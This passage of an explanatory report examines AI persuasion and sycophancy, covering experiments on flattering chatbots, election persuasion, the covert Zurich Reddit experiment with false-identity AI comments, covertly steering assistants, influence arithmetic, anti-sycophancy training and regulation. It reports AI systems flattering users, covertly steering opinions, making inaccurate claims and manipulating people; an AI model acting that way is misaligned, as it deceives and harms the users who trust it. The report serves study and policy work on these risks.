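The estimate also appears to measure movement along the feminism scale rather than towards the AI's side. If flattery helped GPT-4o persuade people whichever stance it took, it would lower ratings in one group and raise them in the other, and these effects would partly cancel out in a combined estimate.

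The labels are also uncertain. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied them, and the researchers checked 19 of the transcripts by hand. The judge had labelled two of the 19 as not sycophantic. One human coder agreed about one of these, and another thought all 19 were sycophantic. If some of the 40 conversations labelled not sycophantic were in fact sycophantic, the two groups were more alike than they seemed, which would hide part of any difference between them.

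A yes-or-no label also treats a conversation with five compliments the same as one with twenty. And sycophancy was not randomly assigned to conversations. For example, GPT-4o may have challenged people more directly when it had strong arguments. Those arguments would have persuaded people by themselves, making the flattery in other conversations look less persuasive than it was.

None of this is evidence that flattery makes people easier to steer. Frantzi and colleagues call their finding a descriptive association, and they tested one model, since retired, on one subject. Their result is a reason to doubt that flattery has a very large effect within ten minutes, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the effect of months of flattery.

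### Moving people who already agree

A system could influence what people do by appealing to views they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggests that this may be easier than changing their minds.

The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who finished signing. Compared with a neutral conversation, a persuasive one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

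Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They also worked slightly harder at a dull clicking task that raised money for it, but that result depended partly on a single petition about child poverty.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few points, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

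Attitudes changed more where people said they had learned more, with a correlation of about 0.85 in both experiments, but there was no such relationship with signing. This makes the separation between attitudes and signing more believable. A prompt that made the AI supply many facts, which had worked very well on opinions elsewhere, was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how to act did better (21.2 points), as did building up from small commitments to larger ones (20.6 points). An AI that could combine all the strategies did best (23.7 points).

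One of the strategies, identity labelling, is telling people that they are the sort of person who would do what the persuader wants. It resembles the flattery that Ana's third assistant used. Its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it worked, but it was not among the three best strategies.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. They had not planned this analysis as a test, so it needs repeating. They did check that the difference in attitude change was not just a result of supporters having no room left on the attitude scale.

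One possible explanation is that people probably sign only when their support is strong enough to justify the trouble. A conversation might change an opponent's attitude a lot and still leave them far from signing, while a supporter may need only a reminder and a link to sign.

If that is right, a system may not need to change people's minds to affect what they do. An assistant that mirrors Ana's support for rent caps could ask her to sign a petition, give money or attend a protest, and she would have no reason to be wary because the request fits her views. Introducing a new opinion, by contrast, would risk losing the approval the assistant gained by agreeing with her.

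Such influence is manipulation if Ana could not endorse it once she saw how it worked, for instance if the assistant had praised her for weeks because a campaign wanted her signature. But she might be glad of a reminder to sign, just as she might be glad to hear from a canvasser. The influence can also do more harm when the view is a bad one. The AI Security Institute's overview *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that extremist groups are using AI to expand their recruitment, which presumably works best on people who are already sympathetic. The overview points out that these reports don't establish how effective the influence is.

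The petition experiments are limited evidence for this. They did not compare an agreeable AI with a less agreeable one, so they can't show that flattering supporters makes them more likely to act. The participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort. People who will sign for a cause they support might not lend it their savings or quarrel with their family over it. And a system that works only on existing sympathies can't choose what they are, so it could get Ana to campaign for rent caps but not against the planning code.

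### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether agreement makes steering more effective, researchers would have to vary the two independently. In the simplest design, chance gives each person one of four assistants:

| | No steering | Steering towards an assigned position |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral assistant** | A | B |
| **Agreeable assistant** | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average opinion in that group afterwards, the effect of steering is B − A with the neutral assistant and D − C with the agreeable one. What agreement adds to steering is the difference between those effects:

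extra effect = (D − C) − (B − A)

Suppose steering moves people 6 points with the neutral assistant and 9 points with the agreeable one. Agreement has then added 3 points to the effect of steering. Group C, which uses the agreeable assistant without steering, is essential because that assistant might change opinions even when it isn't steering. Comparing only the two steered groups, B and D, would count that change as part of the effect of steering.

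Such an experiment would have to be large. The standard error of the extra effect is about 4s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of opinions and N is the total number of people. This is twice the standard error of a comparison between two halves of the same sample. If opinions vary as much as they did in the feminism experiment, s is about 15 on a 100-point scale. The experiment would then need about 7,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 2 points. An experiment the size of the four-week attachment study, which had 2,028 people, could reliably detect only an extra effect of nearly 4 points or more.

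The experiment would also have to last for many conversations, since trust and attachment take time to develop. This is feasible, because other researchers have run a covertly persuasive assistant with real users for eight weeks. The agreeable assistant could agree with people on several subjects for the first few weeks before it began to steer them on another. Both steering assistants should make about the same number of factual claims. Otherwise, the agreeable one might seem less persuasive only because it gave more praise and less evidence.

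A study could separate the effect of praise from the effect of agreement by having some assistants praise people while disagreeing with them, and others agree without praise. It should measure actions as well as opinions, and keep measuring them for some months after the steering stops. To limit the harm, researchers could choose topics on which a changed opinion would do little damage, ask people to consent to possible persuasion, and tell them afterwards what the assistant had been doing.

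The timing of any extra effect would help explain it. If the effect appeared in the first steered conversation with people who had just started using the assistant, the most likely cause would be that they argued back less. If it was absent at first and grew over several weeks, a better explanation would be trust, attachment or the personal information the assistant had accumulated about them. Researchers could then test whether that information contributed by deleting the assistant's memory for half of the participants before the steering began.

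## How much influence could one system have over a whole population?

A political campaign's chatbot would probably change few votes today, because few people would talk to it. An assistant that people already use every day could have much more influence if the effects of repeated conversations added up, but so far there is little sign that they do.

A system's influence on public opinion about an issue depends on how many people it reaches, how often they discuss the issue with it, how much each conversation changes their views, and how much of that change lasts. If any of these is close to zero, the system will have little influence even if the others are large.

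### A worked case

Published figures allow a rough estimate of this influence. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. Support was about 13 percentage points higher than in a control group straight after the conversation and 5 points higher five weeks later.

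McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is 21% of adults, or roughly 55 million people. If a single assistant served them all and argued one side of an issue, and one in ten of them asked about that issue, the assistant would reach 5.5 million people, about 2% of adults.

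change in national support = share of adults reached × change among those reached

Five weeks after each user had one conversation, the overall shift would be 2.1% × 5 points, or about 0.1 points. The assistant would have gained some 270,000 supporters, about one adult in a thousand.

Repeated conversations could do more. If every conversation adds e points, and a share q of the accumulated change survives until the next one, the total settles at

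e + eq + eq² + … = e / (1 − q)

With a conversation every five weeks, e is 13 and q is 5/13, so the total effect is 21 points just after a conversation and falls to 8 before the next. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, q is about 0.83 and the total is far higher. These figures assume that each conversation adds to the effect of earlier ones, but a second conversation might only renew the effect of the first. The table compares the two assumptions, in percentage points of support among the people reached.

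| Conversations | Each one only renews the effect | The effects add up |
|---|---|---|
| One, measured five weeks later | 5 | 5 |
| One every five weeks, measured just before the next | 5 | 8 |
| One a week, measured just before the next | 11 | 62 |

The last figure, 62 points, is impossible if more than 38% of these people already supported the policy, so simple addition must stop being accurate at some point. Nobody knows where, because participants had only one conversation. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. But the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive everyday assistant found little effect on political views, which is hard to reconcile with a shift near 62 points.

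The calculation also assumes that changes in opinion fade at a steady rate. At that rate, less than 2% of the effect would remain after five months, but about 15% remained after five to ten months in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with human experts. Some of the change evidently lasts longer, which would help effects accumulate. Two other assumptions probably make the estimate too high: that people looking something up are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that they hear no opposing arguments in the meantime.

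### Pushing people apart or pushing them the same way

The assistant in this calculation has a slant, meaning it favours the same side with everyone. A mirroring assistant with the same reach would have a different effect. For example, support for a policy in four equal groups might start at 40, 48, 52 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and an assistant might move everyone by 3 points.

| Assistant | Opinions afterwards | Average | Share above 50 | Gap between the extremes |
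|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 48, 52, 60 | 50 | 50% | 20 |
| Mirroring | 37, 45, 55, 63 | 50 | 50% | 26 |
| Slanted in favour | 43, 51, 55, 63 | 53 | 75% | 20 |

Mirroring moves people further toward the side they already favor, so it widens the gap between the two sides without changing which one has the majority. A slant toward one side doesn't change the gap, but it can change the majority because it moves people who were just on the other side of the midpoint across it.

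Mirroring could still affect politics by moving people to act on views they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggests that the greatest concern for real-world influence may be people who agree with a cause but have not yet acted on it. If an assistant makes people on both sides more eager to act, the side that uses it more, or that had more inactive supporters, gains an advantage.

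A slant also matters more when it comes from a single system. Suppose people take advice from N human advisers whose slants are unrelated and typically b points in size. Most of the slants cancel out, leaving an average of about b/√N. With 10,000 advisers and a typical slant of 5 points, the average is about 0.05 points. If one assistant with a 5-point slant advised all the same people, the average would be 5 points. The real difference is smaller because human advisers' slants are related, since people read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties.

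In experiments during three national elections, chatbots slightly strengthened the preferences of people who already favoured the chatbots' candidate and had a stronger effect on people who opposed that candidate, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This may be partly because committed supporters already score near the top of the scale.

In two experiments with representative American samples, Walter (2025) found that a persuasive system can reduce polarisation if someone sets it that task (*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*). Conlon and Schwardmann's mostly agreeable chatbot also brought people's decisions closer together. Real assistants both persuade users and mirror their views, and GPT-4o's conversations about feminism suggest that a leaning shared across conversations can outweigh the mirroring.

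*Risks from AI persuasion* describes two extreme outcomes that could follow. In one, people who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI let themselves and their children see only material that fits their ideology, until society splits into isolated groups. The other is a stable authoritarian state. Effects of a few points that mostly fade within months are far too small to produce either outcome.

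### Chatbots in election campaigns

The three election experiments come from an article in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Participants said which candidate they preferred, then chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for one of them. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the main results:

| Election | Participants | Movement towards a candidate the person had opposed, on a 100-point scale |
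|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points among likely Trump voters, 1.5 among likely Harris voters |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift among Trump voters was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the larger American shift to Harris voters, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* agrees with Waldron that it was Trump's.)

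These points measure how people feel about a candidate, and most people did not change how they planned to vote. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that one in 25 people in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later.

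The chatbots were polite and relied on evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A model instructed to be equally truthful for every candidate could therefore still misinform one side's audience more.

The American shifts were probably smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift came in a separate test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. A system might therefore have more influence over obscure questions, such as whether Ana's city should abolish its planning code, than over the most prominent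 elections.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview did not know that an AI would try to persuade them. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue them out of it. For several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum. Some accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the researchers' draft reported that the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

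This was a rare test on people who were not paid to listen, but it has serious limits. The forum attracts people who want their views challenged, and a delta is a public concession that may not last. Human commenters also chose which posts to answer and how hard to try, so the comparison with them was not randomised. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish it formally after an outcry over the lack of consent.

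### The price of a persuaded voter

Before a campaign's chatbot can persuade anybody, the campaign has to get people to talk to it. Chen and colleagues estimated what this costs by actually recruiting people, and compared it with the cost of video advertisements:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
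|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants from the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the table reduces the advertisement's effect to reflect conditions outside an experiment but doesn't reduce the chatbot's. In the experiments, videos and chatbots were about equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside an experiment, where people pay less attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The table uses the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisement.

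With the median answer, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7. The same reduction would raise the chatbot's cost to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's effect may deserve a smaller reduction, since people who choose to chat are at least paying attention, but even with no reduction the chatbot would cost several times as much as the advertisement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people who came through Meta engaged with it less than those who came through Prolific.

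Paying people to talk to the chatbot would not reach many voters either. Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a reward, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, which could decide only a very close election.

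### The case that attention is the obstacle

Those 73 people illustrate the main sceptical argument. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot. Outside experiments, few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with one about public sector pay, and those who did might have returned to their original views a few months later.

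Ben Tappin, a political psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE) and co-lead author of *Levers*, urges people to be clear about both the potential and the limits of AI persuasion. LSE reports that he and his colleagues think there are probably psychological limits to how much people will change their views. They also note that sustained attention to dense arguments, which made their chatbots most persuasive, may be especially hard to get in real life.

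Hackenburg and colleagues add that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. If so, a less persuasive message can have more influence overall if it reaches many more people. The net effect also depends on what the conversation replaces. If a voter talks to a chatbot instead of a persuasive neighbour, the chatbot may persuade them no more than the neighbour would have.

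*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that most people will keep following little political news, and that AI will tend to reinforce existing habits rather than transform how people understand politics.

Evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 mostly fits this view. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost heavily. The polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, so there was no sign of a late swing towards the side that used AI most. One campaign that texted voters with chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of them, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three people per thousand contacted.

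The text messages are better evidence than the election result. Polls would already reflect any effect of advertisements that respondents had seen, and a national swing the other way can easily hide a persuasive effect of a few points. The advertisements also were not conversations. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) quotes Republican strategists who think that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology, though people who buy such advertisements have a motive to be hopeful.

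Tadepalli also points to covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

### Assistants that people already use

The best reply to the sceptics is that a general assistant doesn't need to win anyone's attention, because people come to it with their own questions, including political ones. McQue reports that millions of Americans ask chatbots for election information, and that some chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates. According to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), researchers worry that these assistants simply validate voters' existing views.

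An assistant's agreeableness may be part of why people keep using it, since many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, at least up to a point. If so, sycophancy helps an assistant keep its audience, which the campaign chatbots failed to do. But the assistant's usefulness may matter much more to users.

The eight-week experiment tests this reply better than any survey. Its assistant led about half of the people who received it into persuasive conversations they would not otherwise have had, whereas only 1.7% of voters answered a campaign's texts. An everyday assistant can therefore overcome the shortage of attention. But political views hardly moved, so the experiment did not refute the other half of the sceptical case, that opinions are hard to change for good.

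An assistant can also influence people without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and invented users, starting from everyday questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. When the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same questions on Reddit.

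These figures are less alarming than they sound. The most common technique, logical appeal, appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones, but it is hard to give advice without offering a reason. Chatbots also tend to write long replies, which leaves room for more techniques. The users were simulated, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. In conversations about mental health, however, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues warn that it could validate harmful beliefs.

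The audit is also a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results to everyday assistants. When models had no instructions to persuade, they invited users to reflect in about 21% of replies, compared with less than 4% when they did. Most persuasion experiments have therefore tested pushier assistants than the ones people normally use.

Better evidence of unprompted influence is the drift in people's opinions about feminism after they talked to GPT-4o with no assigned stance. A drift like this could feed on itself. People influenced by a model write some of the text and give some of the ratings that train its successors. If every point of slant in one generation of models adds f points to the next, an initial slant of s points grows to

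s / (1 − f)

If f were 0.3, for example, a slant of 1 point would grow to about 1.4 points. The slant would grow without limit only if f reached 1, which seems unlikely because opinions fade quickly and models learn from many other sources. This growth is a theoretical possibility, and the value of f is unknown.

### Who would gain

If persuasion is limited by attention, the companies that build popular assistants have the most to gain, because they already have an audience and control what their models say to it. *Levers* warns that powerful organisations with privileged access to persuasive post-training could use it to shape public opinion and further concentrate their power, as LSE reports. A company that did this could lose its users if they found out, but a small slant on an obscure subject would be hard to notice.

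Other organisations can pay to reach that audience or try to influence what the assistant tells it. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which encourages people to stand for office, says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team has built a tool for this, so he has an interest in making this claim. But if he is even partly right, a candidate can reach voters through an assistant they trust without persuading them to open a campaign's chatbot.

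AI gives small groups skilled persuasion at almost no cost. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, whose campaign used AI to text voters despite his dislike of the technology. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, far more than his staff and volunteers could. An extremist group could benefit from the same low cost by taking a freely downloadable model and training it to persuade without any developer's safeguards.

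Even an inexpensive AI persuader needs people to talk to. A small group can find them where strangers already argue, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, or focus on the few people likely to be sympathetic. This may win the group a few hundred committed followers, which would matter a great deal to an extremist group but very little in a national election.

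## What reduces the risk, and what does it cost?

Developers can make assistants much less likely to agree with users, and telling a model to use only accurate information seems to remove much of its power to spread falsehoods. Both remedies have drawbacks. Training against agreement can make a model worse at accepting good evidence, and people like frank assistants less. An assistant that corrects its users also has to be able to change their minds, the same ability that makes manipulation possible. The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI, but breaches are hard to prove.

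### Training against agreement

The right place to intervene depends on where sycophancy starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through every major training checkpoint of three open models. Sycophancy was typically well established before the models learned from people's preferences. It came from the raw text and from instruction tuning, the step in which a model imitates example conversations. Yao and colleagues found that before post-training, models rarely back down when someone objects. The two results are compatible if models learn to back down by imitating the example conversations, because instruction tuning is the first part of post-training. Developers who only clean up the preference ratings would then miss much of the problem. They would also have to check the example conversations and the raw text, which is far more material.

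Later training can still reduce sycophancy. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the usual single score for a reply with five, which reward a model for resisting pressure, keeping to the information supplied, holding a consistent position, avoiding needless agreement and being correct. All five models they trained became less sycophantic. Sycophancy also fell, by up to 17 percentage points, when the user hinted at an answer while asking the question, a form of pressure that the training had not included.

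A model trained to resist pressure from users may also learn to resist evidence. If a user objects to a claim about rents without giving a reason, the assistant should keep its answer, but it should change it if she shows it a study that proves the claim wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured these two behaviours separately in four small open models. They then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both.

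Training a version of Llama only to resist pressure made it 32.9 points less likely to give up right answers to fact-checking questions, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw a reference note containing the evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to use evidence cut yielding on those questions by 26.4 points without reducing its use of evidence. On mathematics problems, however, the same training made Llama yield more often. Across four models and four sets of questions, combined training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases.

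Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which helps explain why they are hard to separate through training. None of the models studied had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the behaviours better.

Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helps moderately and sometimes backfires. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. Sycophancy fell almost to zero in the paper's tests, and the models still responded to real evidence. For Ana, the assistant would work out what it would have told someone who opposed rent caps, then check whether there was a good reason for its answer to her to differ. This method requires some extra reasoning before each reply.

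Making an assistant less sycophantic may lower users' opinion of it. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Under repeated pressure, its accuracy was 81.9%, versus 59.6% without the instruction, and its general knowledge was about the same. But in policy discussions with 200 people, users rated this "objective" version 0.78 points lower for respect on a five-point scale, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The instruction may have changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a more tactful version might get better ratings. Versions told to be more sycophantic than usual were rated no better than the ordinary one.

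A cruder remedy is to limit AI to human speed and message length. These limits eliminated AI's lead over expert debaters, but they would also make an assistant worse at nearly everything else people use it for.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules against their models flattering or manipulating people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a red line against using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also forbids the model to steer users to pursue its own agenda, including by concealing facts or emphasising them selectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged in the version that replaced it in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new version the model should avoid saying things just because users would like to hear them,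 and should treat questions objectively unless asked to pick a side.

The new Spec also addresses the conflict between pleasing users and overruling them. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI argues that a model seeking immediate approval fails people where they most need help, and that a model which privately decides what they "really" want substitutes its judgement for theirs. OpenAI instead wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, then leave the decision to them. For instance, it can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

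These rules allow persuasion. In the 2025 version, if a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should argue in favour of taxes. A developer who builds a product on the model can also give it a political stance. OpenAI's example is a chatbot told to oppose affirmative action, and the company acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard. In ChatGPT, third parties must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Ana therefore has more protection in ChatGPT than in another company's app that runs on the same model.

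Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character than on rules, as Mowshowitz observes. It allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. In doubtful cases, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the working definition of manipulation. Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage a reliance that they would not endorse on reflection, and businesses that use Claude cannot instruct it to manipulate customers against those customers' interests.

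Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In a study that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These subjects were exceptions among those examined, but flattering answers about them are especially hard to check. Published rules do give outsiders a standard for testing models, and make it harder for a company to describe flattery as a matter of taste.

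### Testing before release

Gausen describes five ways to test for influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people, let it talk with simulated users, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, study records of real conversations, or run randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common because they are cheap enough to repeat for every new model. But they measure only what the model writes, and its influence also depends on who reads it, in what situation, and for how long. Gausen therefore regards randomised trials as the gold standard.

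*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, tested a model with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well they worked. A company that only counts manipulative sentences could therefore approve a dangerous model or hold back one that persuades nobody.

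Google also has a formal threshold for harmful manipulation. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), a model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to change their beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in particular high-stakes situations. Google uses a slightly lower alert threshold to identify models that may soon reach it. In April 2026, Google tightened its recommended security for models that reach the main threshold, to protect them from insiders and from outside attackers other than states. The April edition of Google's framework was still the newest in September, and Google still labelled the manipulation threshold exploratory.

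The threshold's wording leaves a lot to judgement, since "substantially" could mean 5 points or 50. The threshold could also miss mirroring, which changes few beliefs on average. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including tests by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has parts on cyberattacks and weapons, but none on manipulation.

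OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, and the company rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and limited tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec.

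This approach has some merit, because the effects of a single conversation mostly fade and nothing in the experiments resembles the mass casualties the framework is meant to prevent. But a rule that counts only sudden or irreversible harms tends to exclude influence that builds up over months, however many people it affects. The Model Spec is also a poor substitute for a threshold, because it describes how the model should behave without setting a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must act.

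### What the law forbids

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To show a breach, a regulator must establish that:

- the system used such a technique;
- the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
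- they made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company could break the law even if its training produced a manipulative model by accident, because the provider does not have to intend the harm. Ana's second assistant would still probably be legal, because it used no technique on purpose and being too sure about rent caps is not significant harm. Her third assistant comes closer to breaking the law because it covertly steered her, but a regulator would have to show that a vote on the planning code caused her or somebody else significant harm.

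The third condition is especially difficult to prove for one person. Suppose that 30 in every 100 people would make a certain bad investment anyway, and that 36 do after talking with an assistant. If the assistant talked nobody out of it, the share of investors who owe their decision to the assistant is

(36 − 30) / 36 = 17%

Any particular investor would therefore probably have made the same mistake without the assistant. This kind of evidence can show that the assistant more likely than not caused an individual's decision only if the assistant at least doubled the rate of such mistakes. A regulator is in a better position than an individual because Article 5 also covers harm to groups, and a randomised trial can show that 6 extra investors made the mistake because of the assistant, even if it doesn't identify them.

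The company holds most of the other evidence. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies, lists what outsiders would need to know: whether the company tested for sycophancy before release and what it found, whether it has compared sycophantic and less sycophantic versions to see which keeps more paying customers, and whether executives' bonuses depend on how many messages people send. Such a comparison or bonus scheme would show a motive, but it would not show that the assistant harmed anyone.

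The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, instead asks developers to look for the danger in advance. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect, including influence on large populations through long conversations. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with duties in the Act that have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce those duties from August 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. OpenAI must therefore assess a risk in Europe that it dropped from its own framework. Under the code, regulators do not have to find a victim,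 but each developer proposes how much risk is acceptable.

American states have begun by regulating companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the companion is not human. New York requires a reminder of this at least every three hours of continued use. California requires reminders for users known to be minors, including suggestions to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

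A missing notice is fairly easy to prove. But a companion chatbot can display every required notice and still agree with everything its user says, so these laws mostly regulate the conditions around sycophancy rather than sycophancy itself. They also may not clearly cover a general assistant that some people treat as a friend.

### What users can do

Notices and warnings have done little to reduce influence in experiments. Warnings about sycophancy made people trust a chatbot less but did not measurably change what they took from it. In simulations, knowing about sycophancy did not fully protect even ideally rational users. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. Most people believed the labels, but an AI-generated message was about as persuasive with a label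 as without one.

Labeling AI systems as AI still lets people decide whether to talk to a machine. It has little downside unless companies or lawmakers treat it as a reason to do nothing else.

Users may reduce the risk more by changing how they ask than by distrusting the answer. In Naveed and Fain's tests, when a user said they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Instructing the model to be objective reduced this to 65.2%, where 50% would mean no bias. Someone who wants an honest opinion should therefore avoid revealing their own or saying who wrote the work.

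Users can also describe a quarrel from the other person's side. If they get the same reassurance in both roles, it is very little evidence of who was at fault. Naveed and Fain tested 1,591 conflicts this way, and the ordinary model's answers cleared both sides of fault in 24.6% of them. With an instruction to be objective, the figure was 19.4%.

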